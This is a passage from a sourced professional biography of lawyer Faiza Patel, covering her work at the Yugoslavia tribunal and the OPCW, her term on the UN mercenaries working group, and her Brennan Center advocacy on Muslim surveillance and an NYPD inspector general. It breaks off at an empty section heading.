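# Faiza Patel: a professional biography, from international law to the Brennan Center

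## What legal training did Faiza Patel have, and what did she do in The Hague?

Faiza Patel is a lawyer who works on government surveillance and civil liberties in the United States. At the Brennan Center for Justice, a nonprofit law and policy institute at New York University School of Law, she is senior director of the Liberty and National Security Program. She grew up in Pakistan. Earlier in her career, she worked in The Hague for the United Nations court that tried war crimes committed in the former Yugoslavia and for the organisation that carries out the worldwide ban on chemical weapons.

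Patel studied at Harvard College and New York University (NYU) School of Law. Her published biographies give no years for her studies or her time at the Yugoslavia tribunal, although she published articles about the tribunal in 1996 and 1997. A 2006 book lists her as an official of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) but doesn't give her start or end date. She later sat on a UN expert group on mercenaries, and her Brennan Center reports date from 2011 onward.

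### Education and name

Her staff biography, the Brennan Center's *Faiza Patel*, lists her birthplace, Pakistan, along with the two schools and the two posts in The Hague. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Faiza Patel* has the same facts in almost the same words, so it adds little confirmation. Just Security's *Faiza Patel*, from a legal blog whose editorial board she sits on, agrees with both and adds four law journals that have published her. None of the three gives her degrees, her subject at Harvard or a graduation year.

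Her publications from the Hague years carry the name Faiza Patel King. We can tell this is the same person because *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (Thakur and Haru, 2006) lists Faiza Patel King as a senior policy officer at the OPCW, the title and employer given in Patel's biographies. Also, three of the four journals that Just Security names (the Emory and NYU journals and the *European Journal of International Law*) each published an article by Faiza Patel King about the tribunal in 1996 or 1997.

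### The Yugoslavia tribunal

The UN Security Council established the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY) in May 1993, during the war in Bosnia. In *Security Council Resolution 827* (1993), it found that the situation, including "ethnic cleansing" to seize and hold territory, threatened international peace. It reasoned that prosecuting those responsible would help restore peace.

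The court consisted of the judges' chambers, a prosecutor and a registry that ran the administration. In the mid-1990s, according to Stringer, a former US Justice Department prosecutor, it had eleven judges, who formed two trial chambers of three and an appeals chamber of five. Judges sat in court on only three days in 1994 and 21 in 1995, then on 131 in 1996 and 176 in 1997. By December 1998 the prosecutor had publicly indicted 56 people who were still facing charges or had faced trial, and 28 were in custody.

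Patel's biographies describe her as a law clerk there. Law clerks research points of law for judges, summarise the parties' filings and help to draft decisions. This research was important at the new court because the judges had few precedents since the trials after the Second World War and had to write their own rules of procedure. Recruitment could be informal. Stanford Law School's *Working at the War Crimes Tribunal* describes how a former US Supreme Court clerk named Robertson called on Theodor Meron, who had just been named to the tribunal, and realised within minutes that he was interviewing her for a job.

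How Patel got her own post is unknown. Her biographies don't include the judge, chamber or cases she worked with, or how long she stayed. Her articles show that she followed the court's decisions closely through 1996. This is consistent with a clerkship in the mid-1990s but doesn't prove one, since an outside scholar could have used the public rulings.

### Her articles on the tribunal

*Sensible Scrutiny*, published in the *Emory International Law Review* in 1996, deals with legal limits on the Security Council when it acts under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which lets the Council order sanctions or military force in response to a threat to peace. The Charter gives no court an express power to review such orders. Lawyers had argued about this since at least 1992, when Libya asked the International Court of Justice to shield it from US and British demands over the Lockerbie bombing. The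 Council backed the demands with sanctions, and the Court declined to order interim protection.

In the Yugoslavia tribunal's first trial, the defendant, a Bosnian Serb named Duško Tadić, argued that the court had no lawful existence. According to Von Sternberg, an immigration lawyer who wrote on the tribunal, the central objection was that Chapter VII of the UN Charter gave the Security Council no authority to set up a war crimes court as a means of enforcement. The defence also argued that a criminal court must be "established by law", but a political body had created this one by resolution.

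The trial chamber held that it had no power to review the Council's decision. Tadić appealed, and the appeals chamber took a different route to the same result. Its ruling of 2 October 1995, the ICTY's *Decision on the Defence Motion for Interlocutory Appeal on Jurisdiction* (1995), is the main text behind Patel's article. The reasoning ran as follows:

- A court may decide whether it has jurisdiction, and this includes deciding whether its own creation was lawful.
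- The Council has wide discretion under the Charter, but law still binds it.
- Article 41 of the Charter lists measures short of force, such as economic sanctions. It does not mention courts, but the list only gives examples.
- The Council has no judicial powers of its own. This did not matter, because it had not handed any over. It had set up a court as a tool for its own task of keeping the peace.
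- "Established by law" cannot mean "created by a legislature", since the UN has none. It means that an international court must offer the fair-trial guarantees found in human rights treaties.

Patel concluded that the tribunal had treated the Council as subject to limits from outside the Charter when the Council created a court under Article 41. The fair-trial standard in the last step of the ruling could be one such limit, because it comes from human rights law. Her paper's title suggests she approved of this kind of review.

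The opposing argument is that a body the Council created should not judge the Council. The reply is that an accused person would otherwise have nowhere to bring the challenge. Patel's reading has good support in the ruling, but the case was a weak test of it because the judges were deciding whether their own court should exist, and they upheld the Council's decision to create it. They established that a defendant could bring the challenge, but left open whether any court would enforce such a limit against the Council.

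Her second subject was how the tribunal dealt with suspects it could not arrest. It had no police force and did not hold trials in the suspect's absence. Under Rule 61 of its procedure, the prosecutor could instead present the evidence at a public hearing. If the judges found reasonable grounds to believe the suspect had committed the crimes, they could issue an international arrest warrant. They made five such decisions between October 1995 and September 1996, including one against the Bosnian Serb leaders Radovan Karadžić and Ratko Mladić.

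*Public Disclosure in Rule 61 Proceedings*, published in NYU's *Journal of International Law and Politics* (1997), considers how much of this material the public should see. The judges were divided on access. When lawyers for Karadžić asked to sit in the courtroom and see the prosecution's evidence, the chamber refused, ruling that defence counsel could do so only at a trial, once the accused had come to The Hague. Two months later, in the case of Ivica Rajić, Judge Sidhwa wrote separately that the prosecutor's evidence should be public unless a specific protective order covered it. Openness allowed outsiders to test accusations that no defence lawyer was there to contest, but it could also expose witnesses while the suspects were still free.

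With Anne-Marie La Rosa, Patel also wrote *The Jurisprudence of the Yugoslavia Tribunal: 1994–96* for the *European Journal of International Law* (1997), a survey of the court's early case law. Tadić's appeal dominated that period for a second reason, which was that it settled which war crimes the court could try. The judges held that the court could try serious breaches of humanitarian law if the rule broken bound the parties by custom or treaty and breaking it carried individual criminal liability. They also held that such crimes could occur in civil wars as well as in wars between states, which mattered a great deal in Bosnia because lawyers disputed which kind of war it was.

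The fourth journal on Just Security's list is the *American Journal of International Law*, but the biography gives no title or year for what Patel published there.

### How the OPCW works

Patel's other employer in The Hague carries out the Chemical Weapons Convention, which bans the development, production, stockpiling and use of chemical weapons. The treaty opened for signature in 1993 and took effect in 1997. By June 2005 it had 167 member states, but Egypt, Iraq, Israel, North Korea and Syria were still not members.

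Members must declare any chemical weapons and the plants that made them. They must also declare much of their civilian chemical industry, because many toxic chemicals have ordinary uses. The treaty sorts the chemicals of most concern into three lists, or schedules. Schedule 1 has the strictest rules, and a country may hold no more than one tonne of these chemicals in total, for purposes such as medical research. The rules also cover some plants that handle no listed chemical, such as those that synthesise more than 200 tonnes of certain organic chemicals a year.

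OPCW inspectors then check the declarations on site through routine inspections. A member that suspects another of cheating can also request a challenge inspection. States that own chemical weapons must destroy them at their own expense and pay for the inspectors who verify the work.

The staff, known as the Technical Secretariat, gather and assess the facts, but governments make the decisions through a conference of all members and a smaller elected Executive Council. Arms Control Law's *Syria stands formally accused of violating the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2020) describes an example from long after Patel's time. The organisation's investigators had found reasonable grounds to believe that Syrian government forces were responsible for several chemical attacks in March 2017, and the Executive Council took up this finding in July 2020.

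The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons is small for this task. *Preparing For The 4th Review Conference Of The Chemical Weapons Convention*, from the Indian defence research institute IDSA, puts the organisation's 2017 budget at about €67.8 million, including €29.1 million for verification, and its authorised staff at about 459.

### Her work at the OPCW

The contributor list in Thakur and Haru places Patel in the Verification Division, which her biographies don't mention. A policy officer in that division would normally analyse what the treaty requires and prepare papers for senior staff and member governments, but no published description of her duties has been found. No public source connects her to a particular inspection, negotiation or destruction programme.

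The best evidence of her expertise is her chapter in the same book, which she wrote in a personal capacity. It cites an OPCW document of November 2004, so she finished it after that date. The chapter is about national law, which is needed because a treaty binds states, and each state must pass its own laws to bind the people and companies on its territory. The matter had become urgent after the attacks of 11 September 2001. In April 2004 the Security Council, in Resolution 1540, ordered all states to adopt laws that would keep chemical, biological and nuclear weapons from private groups. An OPCW survey found that only 96 members, or 58 per cent, had any legislation to carry out the Convention, and only 53 had laws that were comprehensive enough.

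Patel compared Australia and France. Both have large chemical industries, and they represent the two main legal traditions, common law and civil law. She found that both had copied the treaty's basic ban into national law and had set up permits or declarations for the listed chemicals.

Her main concern was chemicals that are on no list. Under the Convention, any toxic chemical counts as a weapon unless someone holds it for a permitted purpose, in a type and quantity that fit that purpose. Some governments argued that they had to regulate only the chemicals and plants open to inspection. Patel answered that the treaty imposes a broad duty covering all toxic chemicals and that inspections are a means to that end. She added that Resolution 1540 had made the argument moot anyway. Of the 96 states with laws, 16 had no penalty for misusing toxic chemicals in general. She proposed a catch-all clause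 that would state the permitted purposes and cover everything else.

She also had smaller criticisms. Australia punished only intentional violations, and she thought it should perhaps punish reckless ones too. France relied on its general penal code to cover citizens who broke the ban abroad, with an odd special rule for lesser offences in countries outside the treaty.

The hardest problem she identified was access for inspectors. In Australia they needed the site owner's consent or a magistrate's warrant. France required only notice for a routine inspection, but a challenge inspection on private property needed permission from a judge, who checked, among other things, that the request complied with the Convention. A judge in either country might therefore block a visit that the state had promised to allow, and under international law a state cannot use its domestic law as an excuse for breaking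 a treaty. Patel advised governments to respect their constitutional rules on private property but to set the standard for a warrant as low as possible and make sure courts could issue one quickly.

She concluded that both countries had largely met their obligations. This was to be expected, because she had chosen two states whose laws the OPCW survey already rated as comprehensive, and she examined their legislation but not its enforcement. The chapter is most useful as a drafting guide for the 43 states whose laws had gaps and for the many members that had no law.

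## What did she do on the UN Working Group on mercenaries?

In June 2010 the UN Human Rights Council appointed Patel to its Working Group on mercenaries, a panel of five unpaid experts who do not represent their governments. Her term ended in 2014 and overlapped with her early years at the Brennan Center. On the panel she worked mostly on private military and security companies, whose services range from guarding buildings and convoys to intelligence work and military flights.

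### What the group can do

The UN Commission on Human Rights, the Council's predecessor, created the group in 2005. The group monitors mercenaries and studies how private military and security companies affect human rights. It meets three times a year, twice in Geneva and once in New York, and reports every year to the Council and the General Assembly.

The group writes to governments about alleged abuses and visits countries that agree to receive it, usually sending two members. It cannot compel anyone to cooperate. Its *Report of the Working Group on the use of mercenaries* (2011) lists 11 country visits and 35 letters of allegation to 25 governments in the group's first six years, and says that 11 governments never answered.

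As chair, Patel met the same limits. In November 2011 she announced that the group would visit Côte d'Ivoire and Libya within two months, but it had made neither trip by its annual report of July 2013. It had postponed the Libya visit because of security concerns and trouble arranging meetings.

### Her dates as member and chair

The Human Rights Council appointed Patel to the working group at its session of 31 May to 18 June 2010, according to UN Geneva's *Human Rights Council Concludes Fourteenth Regular Session* (2010), and the group's July 2011 report lists her as a member. But ILGA's *Working Group on the Use of Mercenaries* (2024), a factsheet from an international federation of LGBTI organisations, dates her term from 2011 to 2014. It also gives 2011 for the four colleagues who joined the year after her, which may explain the mistake.

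She was still a member in July 2013. In May 2014, the Council's president appointed Saeed Mokbil of Yemen as the member from the Asia-Pacific region (UN Geneva, 2014). He very probably took Patel's seat, since she had served as a national of Pakistan, but the exact day she left is unknown. In July 2026, her Just Security biography still incorrectly listed her as a member.

Sources also differ slightly on when she became chair. The *Report of the Working Group on the use of mercenaries* (2012) says the group decided in October 2011 that she would serve as Chair-Rapporteur until December 2012. However, a UN press release of 14 September 2011, republished as Scoop's *Mercenaries* (2011), already calls her the new chair. Her predecessor, José Luis Gómez del Prado of Spain, was due to serve until August. She probably took over within weeks of his last day, and the October decision then set the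 length of her term. Anton Katz of South Africa followed her in January 2013.

By October 2011, Patel had served for little more than a year, but she was the only one of the previous summer's five members still in the group.

### Who counts as a mercenary

The legal definition of a mercenary is narrow, because a fighter must meet every condition in Article 47 of the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions. The fighter must be recruited to fight in an armed conflict and take a direct part in it, mainly for private gain and for much more pay than regular soldiers of similar rank. The definition excludes nationals of the warring parties, residents of territory they control, members of their armed forces, and soldiers whom another state has sent on official duty.

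Patel explained the nationality test at a press conference in New York on 1 November 2011, which the UN summarised in *Press Conference by Working Group on Mercenaries* (2011). A reporter asked about claims that Bahrain's government had lured Sunni Muslims to serve as mercenaries by promising them citizenship. She answered that a person who already had citizenship was not a mercenary, but one who received it only after taking part in combat was. A government can therefore keep foreign recruits outside the definition by giving them citizenship before they fight. Her answer dealt only with citizenship, but for the recruits to be mercenaries there would also have to be an armed conflict, which is doubtful where security forces are putting down street protests.

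The narrow definition of a mercenary lets some hired fighters escape, but it also protects people from loose accusations like those made in Libya. *Use of mercenaries as a means of violating human rights* (2012), the Working Group's report to the General Assembly while Patel was chair, discussed the findings of a UN commission of inquiry on foreigners who had fought for Muammar Gaddafi. The commission thought several groups would probably not qualify as mercenaries, including an organised Sudanese force that the government had brought in and Tuareg fighters recruited inside Libya. Yet Gaddafi's opponents had reportedly detained several thousand foreigners as mercenaries, and people the commission interviewed used the word for dark-skinned people who had taken part in the conflict.

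Employees of private military and security companies usually fall outside it too, so the 1989 UN convention against mercenaries does little to control the industry.

### The country visits

Patel took part in the group's visit to Iraq, but not in its visits to Equatorial Guinea, South Africa or Honduras. As chair, she presented the reports on the Equatorial Guinea, South Africa and Iraq visits to the Human Rights Council in September 2011, according to UN News' *Outsourcing to private security contractors threatens rights, UN panel warns* (2011).

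Gómez del Prado and Amada Benavides de Pérez of Colombia visited Equatorial Guinea in August 2010, according to UN News Centre's *UN independent experts express serious concern at the execution of four men* (2010). They looked into a failed coup by mercenaries in 2004 and an armed attack on the presidential palace in February 2009. Nobody doubted that mercenaries had taken part in the 2004 attempt, some of whom worked or had worked for private military and security companies. The Working Group could not confirm the government's account of the 2009 attack and found credible reports that the authorities had tortured the people they arrested.

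On 21 August, the day after the visit ended, the government executed four men for the palace attack. Their trial had been summary, and the execution came too soon for them to appeal. The group condemned the executions, asked how the authorities had brought the men back from Benin, and called on the government to publish the judgments.

Gómez del Prado and Alexander Nikitin of Russia visited South Africa in November 2010 and focused on its law. After apartheid ended in 1994, many soldiers had lost their careers and sold their skills abroad. A 1998 act banned mercenary activity and required official permission for military assistance in foreign conflicts. The group found that the act had made little difference to the industry. Several companies told the group they often didn't apply for permission because they didn't trust the responsible cabinet committee to be fair or quick. Patel later gave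 three reasons why prosecutions had little effect: the law was pioneering and still had flaws, the evidence was in foreign countries, often with weak legal systems, and the office that handled mercenary cases had too few resources. Parliament passed a stricter act in 2006, after the coup attempt, but it was still not in force in 2012.

Patel and Gómez del Prado visited Iraq from 12 to 16 June 2011 and met ministry officials, judges, members of parliament, civil society groups and companies. In its *Report of the Working Group on the use of mercenaries* (2011) on the visit, the group recorded 117 companies that held a licence or were renewing one, with about 35,000 armed employees. Iraqi rules had become strict, requiring guards to wear company uniforms and carry identity cards, and vehicles to show a badge, because civilians had complained that they could not identify the guards. Incidents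 had fallen sharply, and some people told Patel and Gómez del Prado that there had been none since 2009.

The main problem was immunity for earlier crimes. Order 17, which the US-led occupation authority issued in 2003 and revised in 2004, protected foreign contractors from Iraqi courts for anything they did under their contracts. The best-known case was at Nisour Square, a crowded Baghdad traffic circle where guards from the US company Blackwater killed 17 Iraqi civilians on 16 September 2007. By some accounts the guards believed insurgents were shooting at them, and by others they fired first and at random. Iraq could refuse to renew the company's licence but could not try the guards, and when Patel visited, the US case against them was still pending. A US jury convicted four of them in 2014, and President Trump pardoned all four in December 2020.

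A 2009 agreement between Iraq and the United States ended immunity for contractors working for the US military. It did not mention contractors working for the State Department, which was expected to use more guards as the troops left. Some Iraqi officials told the visiting group that Order 17 still applied, while others said immunity was over. A bill to settle the question had been before parliament since 2008. The group urged Iraq to pass it, and Patel warned in November 2011 that the 2009 agreement would lapse once US forces withdrew.

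In December 2011, under Patel, the group also joined a brief by Human Rights First in two American lawsuits against the contractors CACI and L-3. The brief argued that contractors accused of torture should not escape civil claims by saying they had been engaged in combat activities. In May 2012 a federal appeals court dismissed the companies' appeal and sent the cases back to the lower courts for more fact-finding.

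Katz was chair by February 2013, when Patricia Arias of Chile and Elżbieta Karska of Poland visited Honduras for the group. The *Report of the Working Group on the use of mercenaries* (2013) on Honduras described a private security industry that had outgrown the state. The country had 706 registered companies with 14,787 guards, and the police estimated that another 60,000 guards worked illegally. The police force had at most 14,000 officers, and the unit that supervised the companies had a staff of four. Some companies were reportedly arresting suspects and carrying out evictions. Honduras had joined the convention against mercenaries in 2008 but had not made mercenary activity a crime.

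### The proposed treaty

To address these problems, the group proposed a new convention on private military and security companies. Most of the drafting took place before Patel joined, so she could have contributed only to the final stage. In March 2009 the Council asked the group to consult on a possible text. The group sent a draft to more than 250 experts and organisations that July, and a note on the main elements to all UN member states in January 2010. It received more than 400 suggestions. The last regional consultation took place in April 2010, two months before Patel's appointment, and the draft of more than 40 articles was ready for the Council's session that September.

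Her own contribution was to argue for it. At the November 2011 press conference she described three main duties:

- Each state would keep a national register of companies, which it could use to control the export of their services.
- Each would close gaps in jurisdiction, so that a contractor could not avoid trial because the crime took place abroad.
- An international body would monitor how states carried out the convention.

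The draft would also oblige states to help each other with investigations, which was the kind of help South African prosecutors lacked.

Patel acknowledged that governments agreed on the need for rules but not on their form. Some preferred a voluntary code, and they had two texts to build on. The Montreux Document, which Switzerland and the International Committee of the Red Cross completed in 2008, restates the law that applies to companies in armed conflict and recommends good practices such as open licensing. By mid-2011, 36 states had endorsed it. The International Code of Conduct for Private Security Service Providers followed in November 2010. The industry wrote it with Swiss support, and companies that sign it promise to respect human rights. In March 2011 the British government told Parliament that it would base national standards on the code and check that companies met them, but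 saw no need for a law.

This approach had practical advantages. Companies could sign the code without waiting for states to ratify a treaty. A government could also make the code compulsory, as Switzerland proposed in a draft law of October 2011.

The group under Patel supported the code but thought it could not replace law. In March 2012 it sent detailed comments on the draft charter of the body that was to enforce the code. The draft did not require field inspections. When an outsider complained, the body would examine only whether the company had followed the right procedure, not the substance of the complaint. Companies could also withhold information by citing a contract or a possible lawsuit.

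Patel made the broader case in August 2012, when governments met in Geneva to discuss the draft convention. According to the group's *Annual report of the Working Group on the use of mercenaries* (2013), she argued that international law does not stop states from outsourcing their functions to companies or spell out the minimum a state must do to keep those companies within the law. Few countries had adequate legislation of their own, and the companies worked across borders.

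The charter's drafters could have fixed most of its flaws without a treaty. Her point about borders is harder to answer, because a voluntary code cannot give a court jurisdiction or make one state hand evidence to another. But a treaty binds only the states that join it. The convention against mercenaries had 32 parties in 2011, more than twenty years after its adoption. A convention on companies would achieve little without the United States and Britain, where many of them have their headquarters.

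The UN itself hired private security companies. Patel accepted that it needed private guards where it could not protect its own operations, but she opposed using private military companies in peacekeeping. She said that peacekeepers represent the UN to the public and that private companies are hard to control. In August 2012 her group advised the UN to hire armed security companies only if they had a clean human rights record.

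### Comparing national laws

In 2012, the Working Group compared the laws of South Africa, the United States and Switzerland, which it chose because they had taken different approaches. Patel had compared national laws before, in her chapter on chemical weapons.

| | South Africa | United States | Switzerland (draft law) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bans | Mercenary activity | No comparable ban | Direct participation in hostilities, and services linked to serious human rights abuses |
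| Permission to work abroad | Required for military assistance and for security services in armed conflict | No general licensing system | Companies must notify the government, which can forbid the work |
| Crimes abroad | South African courts can try offences under the act | Civilian courts can try contractors who support Defense Department missions | Fines and prison for breaking the law |
| Main weakness | Slow decisions and little public information | Unclear whether other contractors are covered | No duty to report regularly or to disclose alleged abuses |

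None of the three provided for systematic monitoring once a company had started work. South Africa's 1998 act applied to "armed conflict" but defined it so loosely that prosecutors had to call expert witnesses to prove that one existed. The 2006 act would avoid this problem by letting the president name the countries where companies need permission.

The group called its analysis preliminary, and three countries are a small sample. It also said the research would help it demonstrate the need for a binding treaty, so it had a conclusion in mind before it began. The next round, published in 2013, gave that conclusion more support by finding that only one of 13 English-speaking African countries, South Africa, had legislation on exporting military or security services.

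### Where the treaty stands

At the August 2012 meeting, representatives of 65 states agreed only to recommend two more years of discussion, with a binding treaty as one option among several. The UN Human Rights Council extended their mandate, and they were still considering whether to have a treaty at their fourth session in 2015, after Patel had left. In 2017 the Council set up a new intergovernmental group to work out a regulatory framework, without deciding whether it would be binding. No convention on private military and security companies appears to be in force in 2026, so governments still rely on national law, the Montreux Document and the industry's code.

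## How did she become co-director of the Brennan Center program?

Patel was co-director of the Liberty and National Security Program by March 2011, nine months after her appointment to the UN Working Group on mercenaries. The earliest known use of the title is in the author note of *Rethinking Radicalization* (2011), her first report for the Brennan Center. No public source gives the date she joined or mentions an earlier post there, so she may have joined as co-director or been promoted later. She directed the program with Elizabeth Goitein, according to a New York Times opinion article they wrote together (Patel and Goitein, 2012).

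According to the 2011 author note, Patel had also clerked for Judge Sidhwa at the Yugoslavia tribunal and been an associate at the law firm Debevoise & Plimpton in Washington. Her current Brennan Center biography omits both details. Sidhwa had argued in the Rajić case that the prosecutor's evidence should be public. Patel's 1997 article was about the same question, although nothing shows that she worked on his opinion.

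### What the Center does

The family and former law clerks of Supreme Court Justice William J. Brennan Jr. founded the Brennan Center in 1995. It works on voting rights, campaign finance and other issues by publishing research, bringing lawsuits and lobbying for legislation. It calls itself non-partisan, but its positions are mostly liberal.

The Liberty and National Security Program began in 2004. It works on government secrecy, the treatment of terrorism suspects, and the effect of counterterrorism on privacy and free speech. Foundations, including the Open Society Foundations and The Atlantic Philanthropies, pay for much of this work. In 2011, Patel focused on the civil liberties of Muslims in the United States. Each of her reports from these years combines research with advocacy for a change in policy.

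### The police theory of radicalisation

*Rethinking Radicalization* attacks a theory of how people become terrorists. The New York City Police Department (NYPD) had set it out in a study called *Radicalization in the West*, which used ten cases to describe four stages:

- **Pre-radicalisation:** the person is typically a young, middle-class Muslim man from an immigrant family.
- **Self-identification:** he explores Salafi Islam, a strict form of the religion. Signs include growing a beard, giving up alcohol or cigarettes and joining community causes.
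- **Indoctrination:** he withdraws from his mosque and his beliefs become political.
- **Jihadisation:** he plans an attack, for example by scouting targets and acquiring materials.

The police conceded that not everyone who starts down this path finishes it, but they thought the pattern consistent enough to help predict attacks. The FBI had a similar four-stage model. In 2010 its Houston office presented the NYPD's version to Muslim community leaders and reportedly asked them to report people who were "taking extreme positions".

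Patel called this the "religious conveyor belt" theory and argued that research contradicted it. Britain's security service, MI5, had found no typical profile among British terrorists and no single route to violence. Many of the people it studied did not practise their faith regularly and knew little about it. Marc Sageman, a forensic psychiatrist and former CIA officer, reviewed more than 500 cases and described stages, but he warned that nobody could use them to measure how close a person was to an attack.

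She also found a basic flaw in the NYPD's method. The police had not checked whether their warning signs were more common among terrorists than among American Muslims in general. Patel later cited 193 prosecutions of American Muslims for violent plots in the decade after the 11 September 2001 attacks, out of a population of more than two million. Suppose 17 per cent of those prosecuted had shown a certain sign, and only 1 per cent of other Muslims did. By a rough calculation, police who watched everyone with that sign would have to follow about 20,000 people to find 33 of those prosecuted.

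The same point weakens one of her own arguments. A study of 117 homegrown terrorists in the United States and Britain found that only 17.1 per cent showed low tolerance for other interpretations of Islam. Patel took this as a strong indication that conservative belief mattered less than people assumed. But if the trait is much rarer among other Muslims, it would be strongly associated with terrorism. Her policy depended on the claim that the trait is useless for picking out suspects, which would still be true.

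She proposed ordinary police work instead, such as following up tips and tracing the contacts of known terrorists. She cited a study of 86 plots against American targets between 1999 and 2009, in which observations by police or the public exposed more than 80 per cent of the failed plots. Intelligence reports supplied the first clue in 19 per cent. These figures cover only publicly reported cases, and agencies have reasons to keep their intelligence successes secret.

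Patel also warned that sending informants into mosques would make Muslims less willing to help the police. In a New York-area survey, Muslims who thought the police acted fairly were more willing to cooperate, which supported her warning. She acknowledged that Muslims were still cooperating in 2011, so she had not shown that the damage had occurred, only that it was a risk.

She wanted the Department of Homeland Security to disown the theory publicly, and the Director of National Intelligence to assess whether the government's measures were working. She proposed that the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a federal watchdog, examine their effect on free speech and religion. But President Obama had named only two members to the board, too few for it to operate. She also asked the Justice Department to publish its secret rules on surveillance of religious and political groups, and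 suggested leaving most community outreach to local officials instead of the FBI.

### Her testimony to Congress

The Center released the report in the week that Representative Peter King, the Republican chairman of the House Homeland Security Committee, opened a series of hearings on radicalisation among American Muslims. Opsal (2011) noted in *Rethinking Radicalization After the King Hearing* that the timing brought her press attention, which included an interview with Salon (2011).

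On 20 June 2012 she testified before the committee at a hearing on how Muslims had responded to the earlier hearings. *Testimony for "The American Muslim Response to Hearings on Radicalization"* (2012) disputed the assumptions that radicalisation was widespread among American Muslims and that devout belief led towards terrorism. Nearly nine in ten Muslims in a Gallup poll said that attacks on civilians by individuals or small groups were never justified, a higher share than in any other major religious group. The number of plots fell in 2010 and 2011 after peaking in 2009, and terrorism by American Muslims killed nobody in the country in 2011.

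Others took the threat more seriously. The heads of Homeland Security and the National Counterterrorism Center had told the same committee in February 2011 that the homegrown threat had increased. King and Senator Joseph Lieberman were also concerned, and some people who shared their view argued that the internet let attackers act without a local support network. Patel's figures don't rule this out, because a threat can grow while involving very few people, and a poll of a whole community is weak evidence about its most violent members.

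Her evidence that the hearings had done harm was weaker. She pointed out that anti-Islamic hate crimes had risen by almost 50 per cent in 2010, but King's first hearing took place in March 2011. Hostility was therefore already growing when Congress took up the subject, which is a reason for caution but doesn't prove that the hearings made it worse.

According to her biography on Lawfare, a website about national security law, she testified against "the dragnet surveillance of Muslims". If this refers to the same appearance, the description is loose. She did object to officials asking Muslims to report on each other's religious practices, but most of her statement was about the hearings.

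### The case for a police inspector general

In 2011 the Associated Press began publishing an investigation into how the NYPD watched Muslim neighbourhoods and mosques. The police also admitted showing trainees a film that critics considered anti-Muslim, and said they had done so by mistake. In early 2012 Patel and Goitein argued that the showing of the film reflected a lack of procedures for approving training material, not one sergeant's error, and called for an independent inspector general.

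Patel and Sullivan, in *A Proposal for an NYPD Inspector General* (2012), developed the idea. Andrew Sullivan had been pro bono counsel at the Center. They described a police force with an intelligence service of its own. Its intelligence and counterterrorism units employed about 1,000 officers, cost more than $100 million a year and had staff in 11 places overseas. The equivalent bureau in Los Angeles, the next largest, had 300 officers. Several bodies oversaw the NYPD, but none regularly reviewed its intelligence work:

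| Body | Main task | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Internal Affairs Bureau | Investigates complaints about officers | Part of the police department |
| Commission to Combat Police Corruption | Studies the department's controls on corruption | Few staff and no power to compel evidence |
| Civilian Complaint Review Board | Hears complaints about individual officers | Can only recommend discipline |
| Department of Investigation | Investigates corruption and misconduct in city agencies | No inspector general for the police |
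| City Council | Supervises city agencies | Little staff or expertise in intelligence |

The Council committee responsible for the police held 94 hearings between September 2001 and May 2012. Its members did not question the police commissioner, Raymond Kelly, about what the Intelligence Division was doing until October 2011.

Courts had some control through *Handschu*, a lawsuit that activists brought in 1971 over police spying on political groups. A 1985 settlement required the police to have specific information about a crime before investigating political activity. The court loosened the rules in 2003 at the department's request. Officers could then attend any public event to detect terrorism, but they could not keep what they learned unless it related to possible crime or terrorism. When lawyers in the case later questioned the head of the Intelligence Division, they learned that the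 police had no system for following this restriction.

Patel and Sullivan took their main model from the federal government. After Congress exposed illegal spying by the FBI and CIA in the 1970s, it gradually gave nearly all the major intelligence agencies inspectors general. Glenn Fine, the Justice Department's inspector general, examined the FBI's use of national security letters, which demand customer records from companies without a court order. He found the letters useful, but he also found that the FBI had broken its own rules and that agents had sometimes requested phone records on sticky notes. The FBI adopted many of his recommendations.

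In Los Angeles, for example, the police department's inspector general checked whether the antiterrorism unit had approved its surveillance properly and found that 46 per cent of the files he reviewed lacked the required plan. The police then standardised the procedure.

The New York inspector general would choose which policies to review, see all relevant documents and report regularly to the mayor and City Council, but could not order the police to change anything. The office would protect officers who came forward in good faith and keep sensitive details out of its public reports.

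That last limit is the main weakness of the plan. Patel and Sullivan expected publicity to pressure the department, and the mayor or Council to step in if it refused to act. Their federal example shows that this can fail. After Fine's reports, Congress held hearings on national security letters and then renewed the FBI's powers without adding safeguards.

### How the proposal became law

Soon after the New York Times article appeared, City Councilman Brad Lander echoed it and said he was working on a proposal, according to CrownHeights.info's *Councilman Calls for Independent NYPD Oversight*. He and Jumaane Williams introduced a city bill. Members of the state legislature introduced their own, which Patel also endorsed.

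Mayor Michael Bloomberg said the city did not need an inspector general and would not give up control of its police. Kelly listed the bodies that already watched his department, including local and federal prosecutors. Patel and Sullivan replied that these mostly dealt with corruption and individual misconduct. Prosecutors step in only after a suspected crime, and a policy can be harmful or ineffective without being criminal.

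Opponents also said that an inspector general would make the city less safe. The Brennan Center's *NYPD Inspector General* (2013) answered that the FBI and CIA had worked under inspectors general for decades without claiming that it hampered them. This is reasonable evidence that secrecy and outside review can coexist, particularly since intelligence agencies had predicted similar harm before Congress gave them inspectors general, but it doesn't show that the NYPD would cooperate as well as those agencies had.

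Three former heads of the city's law department backed the bill in a letter and said they would have welcomed such reviews when they were in office. They were Kovner, Zimroth and Frederick Schwarz, who worked at the Brennan Center. The Council passed the bill as Local Law 70 of 2013 and overrode Bloomberg's veto. The law placed the new office inside the Department of Investigation, according to the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project's *Overview of the Office of Inspector General New York City Police Department* (2019), and covered police operations, policies and practices.

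Patel helped to put forward the idea for the office, set out a detailed design and argued for it in public, but Lander and Williams sponsored the law. The Lawfare biography also says she "developed legislation" creating the office, which is more than the record supports. Communities United for Police Reform's *Priorities for the New NYPD Inspector General* (2014) credits a coalition of more than 100 organisations, whose campaign also dealt with police stopping and frisking people on the street. That issue gave the bill support well beyond people worried about intelligence work.

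Philip Eure became the first inspector general in 2014. In August 2016 his office published a review of police investigations into political activity. The office accepted that the police had valid grounds for opening the cases it examined, but found that more than half of the investigations had continued after their authorisation expired. More than 95 per cent of the cases involved Muslims or activity associated with Islam. The review was much like the Los Angeles audit that Patel and Sullivan had held up as a model, and it included figures that the earlier oversight bodies had never produced.

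### State bans on foreign law

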